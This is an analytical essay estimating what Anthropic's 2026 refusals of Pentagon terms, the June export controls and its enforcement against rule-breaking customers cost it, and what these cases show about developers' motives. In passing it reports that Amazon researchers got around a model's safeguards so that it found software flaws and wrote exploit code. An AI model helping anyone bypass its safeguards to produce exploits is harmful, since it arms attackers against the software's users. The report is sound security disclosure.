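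The military stopped using Claude gradually. In mid-June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic may not have earned much from the military's continued use, since Amodei had offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

Contractors probably accounted for more of the loss than the Pentagon's own contract. Rao expected Anthropic to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the full measures stood. The legal restriction was narrower than those losses suggest. In March the government's lawyer agreed that the section 3252 designation still allowed a contractor to use Claude Code under a general license to write software for a military system. A cautious contractor might have dropped Claude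 anyway, because it could lose its Pentagon business if it misjudged the rules, and it could buy other good models. Trade groups for government contractors told the court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance".

Anthropic also lost civilian business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction lifted the ban for civilian agencies after a month, but a contractor that has already rebuilt its product around another model has little reason to switch back.

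Some agencies soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, and gave government partners access. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House had considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, but that the government couldn't keep the company out for long. The court cited news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The renewed use helped Anthropic's standing more than its revenue, since the company said it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

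### Investors

Rao had also warned that the government's actions could shake investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, did abandon a planned investment. The dispute may not have been its only reason, because Anthropic had already quarreled with the administration over state regulation of AI.

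Anthropic had no trouble finding other investors. In February it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In late May it raised another $65 billion at about $965 billion, according to Particle News. Rao's warning therefore seems to have been too pessimistic, though the valuation might have been higher without the dispute. If the dispute lowered the price of the new shares by 1%, Anthropic's existing owners gave up about $650 million of value in the May round, several times what the Pentagon contract could have paid in the rest of the year.

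### What the new users were worth

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The ranking is one of the few measured facts in the dispute, but it measures popularity rather than revenue. Most people who download a free app never pay for it, and their use takes up computing power, which Anthropic was short of.

Consumers are also a small part of the business. PitchBook put enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which leaves about $2.8 billion of February's $14 billion run rate for everyone else. The chart position doesn't show how many people subscribed because of the refusal or how long they stayed. If one million new subscribers paid $20 a month from March to December, the gain would be $200 million, more than twice the $83 million that the Pentagon might have spent over the same months. If only 100,000 people subscribed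 and they left after three months, the gain would be $6 million.

Anthropic might also have lost some existing users if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its deal, and Anthropic's customers and employees may have been more likely than OpenAI's to choose the company for its principles. The refusal therefore had some value even if it attracted nobody new, because it spared Anthropic a similar backlash.

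### Why growth does not show that the refusal was free

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May. Its actual revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, about $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. This growth does not prove that the government's penalties did no harm, or that the publicity brought in enough revenue to make up for them.

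The cost of refusing is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned had it agreed. Its run rate in May was $47 billion. If the run rate would have been $49 billion had Amodei accepted the terms, the refusal was costing Anthropic $2 billion a year, even though its revenue had more than tripled. If it would have been only $46 billion, the refusal was adding $1 billion a year. The published accounts fit both possibilities equally well, because Anthropic was growing so fast that a difference of a few percent either way would not show in the total.

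Anthropic's revenue grew faster after the refusal, but it is very unlikely that goodwill explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic said in February that its run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, it would have risen from $14 billion in mid-February to about $27 billion by the end of May, $20 billion less than the actual figure. If consumers still supplied a fifth of revenue, they accounted for less than $7 billion of the $33 billion increase, including those who would have subscribed anyway. Business customers supplied the rest, and they were more likely to have bought the model because it wrote good code than to reward Anthropic's stand on surveillance.

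Anthropic's shortage of computing power is a better reason to think the loss was small in the spring. Particle News reported that rapidly growing demand was straining Anthropic's supply and led the company to secure a large amount of capacity from other companies. Anthropic could therefore probably resell most of the capacity that departing defense contractors had used.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, an increase of "only" 45%, and attributed the slowdown mostly to the products. He wrote that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, some objected to how long the company kept data from Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He didn't list the Pentagon dispute as a cause, which is weak evidence that its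 effect was minor. Lost customers matter more when demand slows, because there may be nobody to replace them. But Anthropic was still buying expensive short-term computing power that quarter, so it probably had little idle capacity.

A proper measurement would compare Anthropic's sales to defense contractors with its sales to similar companies that have no military customers, before and after 27 February. If sales to both groups had been growing at the same rate until then, the gap that opened afterward would be a fair estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost from contractors. Anthropic presumably has the data to do this, but outsiders don't.

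The estimates here assume that agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would have avoided the penalties, as Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests. Lin, however, took the government's later arguments as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have prevented them. If she was right, part of the damage came from Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon rather than from its refusal.

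### What Anthropic told investors about its political risk

Anthropic's political standing affects more than the sales it lost in 2026, because the government also regulates the company and can restrict what it sells abroad. In *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, published in June, The Next Web expected the Pentagon dispute to be the most prominent risk the company would have to disclose before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that risks took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the filing Anthropic published in October.

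Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. It said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Smith had reported a similar problem in March, when customers held up $80 million of deals over cancellation rights, and the warning suggests that Anthropic was still concerned about it seven months later. The company also warned that the government might apply the rules more strictly to Anthropic than to its competitors.

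Such warnings are poor evidence of how likely the harm is, because they are a routine part of selling shares. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that companies frequently caution investors about changes in regulation, particularly if they sell to the government. A company that leaves out a risk can face lawsuits if its share price falls, so its lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

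Anthropic said that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February orders, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). By then it had more than six months of sales data since the orders. If it had already suffered a loss that mattered to investors, describing that loss as merely possible could have misled them. Anthropic therefore probably hadn't seen a large loss by the autumn. For a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months, however, even a few hundred million dollars might not have counted as material.

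Despite the dispute, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a partnership that gave state agencies and local governments a 50% discount on Claude. It is unclear whether the quarrel with Trump helped Anthropic get the deal, and at half price the deal wouldn't replace much of the lost federal revenue.

### Did the dispute lead to the June export controls?

The government's most disruptive action against Anthropic in 2026 was a Commerce Department order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

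If the government issued the order because of the Pentagon dispute, the resulting losses should count as a cost of Anthropic's refusal. The order left the reason unclear. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials and reporters offered explanations over the following days.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official said the controls came about because Anthropic hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told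 Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording supports this. When he withdrew the controls, he cited a new assessment of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it.

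The administration denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks wrote that people linking the two were "wrong", and a White House official told Axios that they were completely unrelated (*They screwed us*, 2026). These denials are weak evidence, since officials would probably have said the same if they had been retaliating, especially while a court was considering whether they had already done so once.

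There are still good reasons to suspect a connection. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for any model that writes secure code. If they were right, the official reason doesn't explain why only Anthropic received an order. Two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

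The government answered that Mythos was more capable than anything else on the market. According to Fortune (2026), an official said that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed this level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI's experience later in June partly supports this explanation. Although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. The government still treated the two companies differently, because OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

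The way the controls ended also makes it less likely that they were retaliation. Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the behavior Amazon had found, and the Commerce Department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June without asking Anthropic to give up its limits on surveillance or weapons. An administration that wanted to punish the company for those limits would have had little reason to lift the restrictions so quickly.

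The controls therefore probably had a different cause, though the earlier Pentagon dispute may have affected how the government responded. Axios reported that personality clashes contributed to both disputes. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have accepted its assurance that the flaw was minor, or given it a week to fix the problem. The Pentagon dispute was one reason they didn't trust it. Another was Anthropic's lobbying on state regulation, which it would have done even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

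### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. At its late-May run rate, Anthropic would have earned about $2.45 billion in that time. If a tenth of that revenue depended on the two new models (an invented share) and no customer switched to an older one, the shutdown cost about $245 million. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many customers could use an older Claude model instead and, as Axios pointed out, the new ones were expensive to run. Paid subscribers were getting them at no extra charge for the first two weeks, so for part of the period the shutdown may even have saved Anthropic money.

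The longer-term effect could be worse. Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, said of the models that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off". A company that builds its customer service on Claude now has a reason to keep a second supplier ready, and customers that do so are easier for competitors to win over. But future models from OpenAI and Google could face similar orders, so Anthropic may not lose much ground to American rivals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thought open models would benefit, because no government can switch them off.

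Anthropic also had to agree to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the government can still switch off Anthropic's best models if relations get worse. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Roytburg, had predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The reconciliation took longer than he expected.

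### Low and high estimates

The estimates below are of revenue from March to December 2026, except where noted in the table. "Hundreds of millions" is taken to mean $200 million to $500 million. The low figure for Pentagon work assumes that Anthropic lost half of $200 million, and the high figure that it lost all of $500 million. The figures for civilian agencies are assumptions, starting from about a month of lost sales.

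| Item | Kind of evidence | Low | High | What is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon and defense contractor work, including the $200 million contract | Forecast, with some reported departures | $100 million lost | $500 million lost | How many contractors dropped Claude, and for which work |
| Civilian federal agencies and their contractors | Reported cutoffs, assumed amounts | $10 million lost | $200 million lost | How many came back after the injunction |
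| Delayed or abandoned commercial deals | Reported | Almost nothing | $500 million lost | How many customers signed later |
| June export controls | Reported shutdown, assumed amount | Nothing | $245 million lost | Whether the dispute contributed, and how many users switched to older models |
| New subscribers | Measured chart position, assumed amount | Nothing | $200 million gained | How many paid, and for how long |
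| Cost of raising money (not revenue) | Assumed | Nothing | $650 million lost by existing owners | What investors would have paid without the dispute |
| Political standing | Reported | No estimate | No estimate | Whether regulators will treat Anthropic more harshly than its rivals |

The four revenue losses total between $110 million and about $1.4 billion. The high total is about 4% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and it includes losses from the export controls, which the dispute probably didn't cause. If the new subscribers were worth $200 million and the losses were at the low end, the refusal produced a net revenue gain of $90 million.

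Anthropic probably lost even less profit than revenue. If it had a 40% margin and resold 70% of the unused capacity, each dollar of refused sales would have reduced its profit by 12 cents, for a total of between $13 million and $173 million.

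## Revenue from customers who break usage rules

Developers also give up revenue when they enforce their rules against customers who are already paying. These losses rarely make the news, because developers close accounts one by one and seldom name the customers. In its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who broke its rules. That is $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, more than the highest estimate of what the Pentagon dispute cost the company. Anthropic earned this money, however, and it forgoes revenue only when it closes an account that would otherwise have kept paying.

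### What the estimate counts

The estimate covers customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms, EconoTimes reported. It counts the revenue Anthropic recorded from them before it limited or ended their access. No breakdown by type of violation has been published. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a public page about enforcement, lists the rules that can get a user banned: the usage policy, the consumer and commercial terms, and the supported region policy, which excludes countries such as China. A business contract would normally bind the customer to the region policy too, so revenue from barred regions is probably included in the 5% to 7%, but outsiders can't confirm this.

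Distillation probably brought in little of the money directly. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused in February had about 16 million exchanges with Claude. At $1 per exchange, an invented price that is probably too high, they would have paid $16 million, or about 1% of the low estimate. In June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another massive campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). At the same price, it would have had to be about a hundred times the size of the earlier campaigns combined to account for even the low estimate.

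Ordinary subscribers are also unlikely to explain most of it. A person paying $20 a month pays $180 in nine months, so it would take 9.2 million rule-breaking subscribers to reach $1.66 billion. Companies and programmers with much larger bills are a more likely source. The Free Press Journal names ByteDance and Ant Financial among the barred companies that reportedly kept using Claude, and people who resell access to many users would also have large bills. This fits 袁's guess that Chinese users supplied a considerable part of the revenue, but heavy users elsewhere who broke other rules would fit the figures equally well.

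Anthropic seems to have identified the violators first and then estimated what they had paid. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't caught, and the company warned that it may change as monitoring improves. The estimate could also overstate revenue from prohibited use, because it appears to count all of a violator's spending. If a software firm paid $1 million and only one of its teams broke a rule, most of that $1 million came from legitimate work.

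### The share in dollars

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing on 2 November, which made an exact conversion possible. Its revenue for the nine months was $33.242 billion:

$33.242 billion × 5% = $1.66 billion

$33.242 billion × 7% = $2.33 billion

Anthropic's revenue from customers who broke its rules averaged $185 million to $259 million a month, about as much as the Pentagon could have paid the company over their two-year contract.

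| Case | Sum | Period | Did the developer receive the money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's follow-on work on Project Maven | At most $125 million to $150 million | One year | No |
| Microsoft's partnership with Unit 8200 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, as forecast in 2023 | Five years | Partly, until the cutoff |
| Anthropic's sales to Chinese-controlled companies | "Low hundreds of millions" or "several hundred million" dollars | Not stated | No, except from companies that kept their access |
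| Anthropic's losses from the Pentagon dispute | $110 million to $1.4 billion, a rough estimate | March to December 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's sales to customers who broke its rules | $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion | January to September 2026 | Yes |

The last sum is the largest partly because Anthropic had grown so much by 2026. The same share of its roughly $4.5 billion in 2025 revenue would have been $225 million to $315 million, close to what Anthropic said it lost by cutting off Chinese-controlled companies.

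### When earned revenue becomes forgone revenue

If a customer who breaks the rules pays Anthropic $1 million a month from January until Anthropic closes the account at the end of September, the customer adds $9 million to the estimate, but Anthropic has not yet forgone any revenue. From October it forgoes $1 million a month, unless the customer would have left anyway. If the customer returns under another name, the rule has failed and Anthropic keeps earning the money. If Anthropic sends a warning instead of closing the account and the customer starts following the rules, Anthropic loses only what it earned from the prohibited use, and the rule has worked.

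The 5% to 7% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what Anthropic could lose from the customers it has identified than to a forecast. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth and make its results less predictable, but it gave no amount or date. Nolan reports that Anthropic did estimate the effect of price cuts and contractual discounts between the second and third quarters, at about $600 million.

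Closing rule-breakers' accounts could noticeably slow a developer's growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $16.956 billion. If rule-breakers had supplied 6% of that, about $1 billion, and Anthropic had closed all their accounts on 1 July without anyone returning, its revenue would have risen only 38%. Investors who value a company on its growth would care much more about that difference than about a $200 million contract.

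Losing these customers reduces revenue but may not reduce profit, because serving them takes computing power. The short-term capacity behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to the filing quoted by Nolan. If serving a dollar of sales costs 60 cents on average, and short-term capacity costs twice the average (both invented figures), a customer served with short-term capacity brings in $1 and costs $1.20, so Anthropic would save money by closing the account. With the same 60-cent average, Anthropic would break even if short-term capacity cost about 1.67 times the average.

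Anthropic couldn't have saved that money immediately, since even short-term contracts take time to expire. But it expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September, when it was buying a lot of expensive capacity, so stricter enforcement may have cost it very little. Enforcement will become more expensive if capacity becomes plentiful. Anthropic arranges its long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it could close a large account after paying for the computers that customer would have used.

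Shareholders may object if enforcement starts to reduce profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them a legal defense for closing profitable accounts, though it doesn't oblige them to close any particular one.

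### What Anthropic has done about violations

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. Business growth must explain part of the increase, but revenue rose only about fivefold between the same periods, from $3.3 billion to $16.3 billion. That suggests stricter enforcement, more rule-breaking or both.

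The number of bans is a very poor measure of lost revenue, because a developer can lose $10 million a year by closing one corporate account and nothing by banning a million free ones. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the accounts it banned were paying.

Some of the bans were mistakes. If all of the roughly 42,000 users who won their appeals had been paying $20 a month, the company would have lost a trivial $840,000 for each month they were suspended. The harm to its reputation could be worse. 袁 describes a user whose account Anthropic closed after more than a year because its systems judged him to be under 18. Another longtime subscriber lost his account, opened a new one that lasted a minute, and then got the old one back with an apology. A business that has built its product on Claude can't easily tolerate that uncertainty.

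In October Anthropic described a new system that uses two stages of classifiers to detect distillation. For certain kinds of request, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent ones. A million innocent requests of those kinds could still produce nearly 1,000 false alarms, so Anthropic can't sensibly ban a customer for a single flag. The company can limit or close accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. It said it had already banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the activity starting.

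An account that lasts two hours earns Anthropic almost nothing. Faster detection should therefore reduce the share of revenue that comes from violators, as Anthropic expects, and it may prevent large accounts from building up. But the reported share would also fall if violators became better at hiding, so an investor who saw it drop to 2% next year couldn't tell from that number alone which had happened.

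Anthropic also updated its policy on 12 November, but users described uneven enforcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Chinese passports, while others could still use Claude. One user said on a forum in October that he had taken no precautions and that all three of his accounts still worked, although Claude had stored the fact that he was in mainland China.

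### Lax enforcement or candid disclosure?

Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic got public credit for its restrictions while it kept earning money from people who ignored them. The company records revenue as it provides the service, so it earns money from violators until it finds them. Some Chinese-controlled companies were still using Claude about ten months after the cutoff, and Anthropic expanded the enforcement it described to investors only after that. An account isn't hard to find when its stored data places the user in a barred country.

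The sums make this criticism uncomfortable for Anthropic. Suppose a fifth of the revenue from rule-breakers came from Chinese-controlled companies. That share, chosen only for illustration, would be $332 million to $465 million, about as much as the "several hundred million" that Amodei told the Pentagon his company had given up by refusing such companies. He made that claim in February, before most of the revenue from rule-breakers came in. Anthropic has published nothing that rules out a share of a fifth.

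Anthropic's defenders can answer that the rules are hard to enforce. A request to fix a program looks the same whether it comes from Amsterdam or Beijing, and a customer trying to deceive the company won't disclose its owners. Closing accounts on weak evidence would punish honest customers, including Chinese people living in countries where they may use Claude. A developer also discovers many violations only by monitoring how customers use the model, and by then it has already earned some money from them.

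These difficulties explain only some of the delay. Large companies run up large bills, and Anthropic could check the ownership of its thousand biggest customers by hand for a tiny fraction of $1.66 billion. The defense is most convincing for small accounts and resellers.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure. It had to warn investors about serious risks, and revenue that it planned to cut off was an obvious one, so it probably had to say something. But it might have been able to warn about enforcement in general terms, and it chose to give a number, which is critics' best evidence.

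The number also makes Anthropic look worse the harder it searches for violations, because it includes only revenue from the rule-breakers Anthropic finds. A developer that never checked would report zero. Suppose one developer gets 6% of its revenue from rule-breakers and detects 80% of that revenue, while another gets 10% and detects 20%. The first would report 4.8% and the second 2%, even though the second has more rule-breaking and weaker enforcement.

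Anthropic told investors that the gap between providing a service and catching a violation is common across the industry, EconoTimes reported. If that is right, OpenAI and Google also earn money from customers they later ban. But counts of banned accounts wouldn't show which company tolerates more violations, because they mix free users with paying ones and depend on each company's rules. A fair comparison would need each company's share of revenue from violators, how long those violators had been paying, and an independent estimate of how many the company missed.

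Even Anthropic's figure leaves out violations the company can't detect. For example, it couldn't see the military's prompts on classified networks, so it could have earned money from prohibited surveillance there without counting it. When a developer can't see how customers use its model, a low rate of detected violations isn't evidence that they are obeying the rules.

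## What the cases together show about developers' motives

Only two of the eight refusals below could have cost the developer much more than 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic made both. These percentages are rough estimates because several of the dollar amounts are based on forecasts or assumptions.

| Refusal | Sum forgone and share of revenue | Political penalty | Offsetting gains | How long it lasted | Did a rival take the business? |
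| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: follow-on work on Project Maven, 2018 | At most $125 million to $150 million a year, or 0.1% | Accusations of helping China | End of a staff revolt | Pledge dropped in February 2025 | Yes, Palantir and others |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: facial recognition, 2020 | Almost nothing | None known | Good publicity, less liability | Amazon's moratorium continues; IBM later signed a related UK contract | Not known |
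| OpenAI: military uses | No known lost sale, probably under 0.5% | None known | Few, if any | Until January 2024 | Microsoft offered the Pentagon OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic: Chinese-controlled companies, 2025 | "Low hundreds of millions" or "several hundred million" dollars, perhaps 2% to 6% | Objections from Beijing | Protection from distillation, some credit in Washington | Still in force, with evasion | Partly; Zhipu courted the customers |
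| Anthropic: surveillance work for US law enforcement, 2025 | Undisclosed, probably under 1% | Complaints from administration officials | None known | No known change | Not known; sometimes no rival had clearance |
| Microsoft: Unit 8200, 2025 | Perhaps $60 million a year, or 0.02% | Less Israeli defense business, partly for other reasons | Lower legal risk in Europe | No known change | Reportedly Amazon |
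| Google: drone swarm contest, 2026 | Under $100 million, or less than 0.1% | None known | None known | A single decision | Not known |
| Anthropic: the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, 2026 | $110 million to $1.4 billion, or 0.3% to 4% | Government-wide ban, later blocked; exclusion from Pentagon work | New subscribers, staff loyalty | Still in force | Yes, OpenAI, Google and xAI |

Most of the refusals that still stand are too recent for their survival to be much evidence of developers' motives. Google kept its pledge for six years and eight months before dropping it, while Anthropic's cutoff of Chinese-controlled companies is 15 months old. Amazon's moratorium has lasted longer, but keeping it costs the company almost nothing.

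The table is also a biased sample, because it includes only refusals that became public. Companies like to announce refusals that make them look good, but Google's withdrawal from the drone contest came out through records that Bloomberg obtained, and Anthropic's refusals of law enforcement work came out because officials complained. There are probably other undisclosed refusals, which would be good evidence of commitment, and many undisclosed acceptances, which would be evidence against it.

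### Six explanations for the same refusals

The small size of the market largely explains the early cases. The 2020 withdrawals cost almost nothing, and both OpenAI and Google dropped their military restrictions as demand grew. But although a small market made refusing easy, it doesn't explain why companies chose to refuse. IBM could have phased out its facial recognition product without writing to Congress. Market size also doesn't explain the cutoff of Chinese-controlled companies or the Pentagon refusal, where Hegseth had threatened penalties far larger than the contract.

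Staff pressure explains the Project Maven case better than the others, though it also played a part at Microsoft. Pressure alone isn't enough to make a company refuse a contract. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees asked the company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and it signed anyway.

At Anthropic, staff pressure is hard to separate from executives' own commitment. Understanding AI pointed out that Amodei faced a lot of internal pressure to stand firm and that the company's reputation for safety had helped it recruit leading researchers. Founders who hire people for their principles make those principles harder to abandon later. An Anthropic executive who no longer cared about surveillance would still have had to worry about resignations. But nobody has reported a staff campaign behind the cutoff of Chinese-controlled companies.

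A refusal can attract customers as well as recruits. Harbaugh's Atlantic article *Anthropic's Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off* gives the example of Denver Riggleman, a former Republican congressman who leads a cybersecurity firm. He had been considering several AI suppliers and chose Anthropic because of its stand. Concern for the brand also fits the facial recognition withdrawals, which three companies announced within four days during a national protest. It doesn't fit Google's silence about the drone contest or Anthropic's refusal to comment when its law enforcement restrictions became news.

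Legal risk helps explain why Microsoft acted against an archive stored in the European Union, and the prospect of tighter export rules may have made the Chinese cutoff easier. Legal risk can't explain the Pentagon refusal, because Anthropic could lawfully have accepted the terms, and refusing them led to litigation in two courts. Protection from competitors fits only the Chinese cutoff, and even there it doesn't explain why Anthropic refused companies that build no models. It doesn't fit the Pentagon case because the refusal sent work to Anthropic's competitors.

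The remaining explanation, moral or safety commitment, fits Anthropic's three refusals and Google's withdrawal from the drone contest better than the others do, but it can be made to fit almost any conduct. Amazon suspended face matching for police but signed the Nimbus contract, and Anthropic refused to power fully autonomous weapons but let Claude help choose targets. Each company could be following a sincere but narrow principle. But if outsiders infer that principle from whatever the company did, no conduct could count as evidence against this explanation.

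A fairer test is whether the company stated its rule before the rule cost it revenue, and then kept it. Anthropic passes on surveillance. Microsoft passes in part, because its terms already barred mass surveillance of civilians, but it enforced them against Unit 8200 only after the press reports. Google and OpenAI fail because they dropped rules they had also stated in advance.

Anthropic's three refusals are stronger evidence together than any one alone to the extent that they had separate causes. In the earlier example, where committed companies refuse 90% of the time and uncommitted ones 30%, one refusal triples the odds that a company is committed, which raises an even chance to 75%. Three independent refusals multiply the odds by 27, which raises an even chance to 96%. If a single commercial strategy produced all three, the second and third add nothing, and the estimate stays at 75%.

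It is hard to think of a single commercial strategy that would explain all three cases. A company trying to please Washington would cut off Chinese-controlled customers but would not annoy the FBI and the Pentagon. A company trying to please civil libertarians might annoy both agencies, but it would not cut off Chinese-controlled customers, because civil libertarians have little reason to care whether a Chinese-owned toy retailer can use Claude. The estimate should therefore be well above 75%, although these percentages are invented and a company could try to please both groups at once.

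### What commentators made of the Pentagon refusal

Scott Alexander drew one of the more hopeful conclusions in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, an Astral Codex Ten post written before Hegseth carried out his threat. He wrote that he would have chosen a different hill to die on but was "encouraged that they even have a hill". He also saw the refusal as evidence of Anthropic's views on other risks. The company had recently published work saying that it was less than maximally worried about AI systems scheming to gain power and would concentrate on smaller risks such as human misuse. This could have been its honest opinion or an excuse to drop inconvenient safety work. Since Anthropic was willing to suffer for its position on misuse, Alexander inferred that the opinion was honest and might change if evidence of power-seeking grew.

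The refusal supports the claim that Anthropic worries about misuse. It is much weaker evidence that the company worries about power-seeking, because the Pentagon never asked it to give up anything on that subject. Anthropic could sincerely worry about surveillance and still play down another risk because taking it seriously would slow down its products.

In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) admired the stance but called it "primarily posturing". They argued that the leading models are almost interchangeable, since users prefer the best to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. Companies with such similar products compete on reputation, so posing as a hero to civil libertarians could be worth more than the lost contracts. They also noted that Anthropic had chosen to work with Palantir in 2024 and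 the Pentagon in 2025, so it knew what kind of customer it had.

Their comparison of the gain in reputation with the lost contracts leaves out most of the cost Anthropic could foresee. Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works with the military. The earlier calculation, which used invented probabilities, put the expected loss at $675 million. To make that up in a year, Anthropic would have needed about 2.8 million new subscribers paying $20 a month.

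That was possible. Downloads of Claude passed one million a day in early March, according to an Anthropic executive quoted by Harbaugh. But downloads bring in no money by themselves, and a Super Bowl campaign had put Claude in the top ten before the dispute. It would have been reckless to risk the company's business with defense contractors in the hope of a surge that size.

George Landrith, who heads the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, also thought the dispute was about image. He had led a coalition letter urging Hegseth to cancel the contract and treat Anthropic's behavior as a supply chain risk. In the Washington Examiner article *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, he called the result a "branding coup". He argued that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that Pentagon policy disavows weapons that fire without human involvement, so Anthropic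 was making a show of demanding protections it already had.

If the protections were redundant, though, the Pentagon could have written them into the contract without giving anything up. There is also evidence that they weren't redundant. *Anthropic has played the game, and lost*, by David Shapiro (writing as daveshap), cites an Axios report that Emil Michael was on the phone offering a last-minute deal when Hegseth announced the designation. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore seem to have had a substantive disagreement.

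Landrith also hinted at a political motive, describing Amodei as a donor to Kamala Harris and accusing Anthropic of imposing its boardroom's politics on the military. But a company driven by hostility to Trump would have been unlikely to build custom models for his administration's intelligence agencies, permit offensive cyber operations, and offer Claude at nominal cost during the war with Iran. The surveillance restriction also dates from 2024, before Trump returned to office.

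Shapiro himself thought Anthropic had "confused having principles with having cards", expecting the military's dependence on Claude to protect it when the Pentagon had already lined up replacements. He thought Amodei could have negotiated quietly, as OpenAI apparently did, and let the Pentagon claim a victory. If Shapiro is right, Anthropic expected to lose less than it did, and its refusal on 26 February is weaker evidence of commitment. His account doesn't explain as easily why the company kept both restrictions after the penalties arrived. His prediction of a "shrinking market share" has also held up poorly, since Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled within about three months.

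Shapiro also criticized the limits as too narrow to matter. By Anthropic's own account, they hadn't affected a single government mission. Claude could still analyze intelligence that people would use to plan lethal strikes, and Shapiro called the line between that work and the killing itself "a polite fiction". This is a good objection to treating Anthropic as an opponent of military AI, which it has never claimed to be, but it is less convincing as an argument about motives. A company with no real attachment to its rules would first give up the ones that hardly affect anyone, particularly if keeping them could endanger its business. However, narrow limits were also easier to defend in public, so a company interested only in its image might have chosen the same two.

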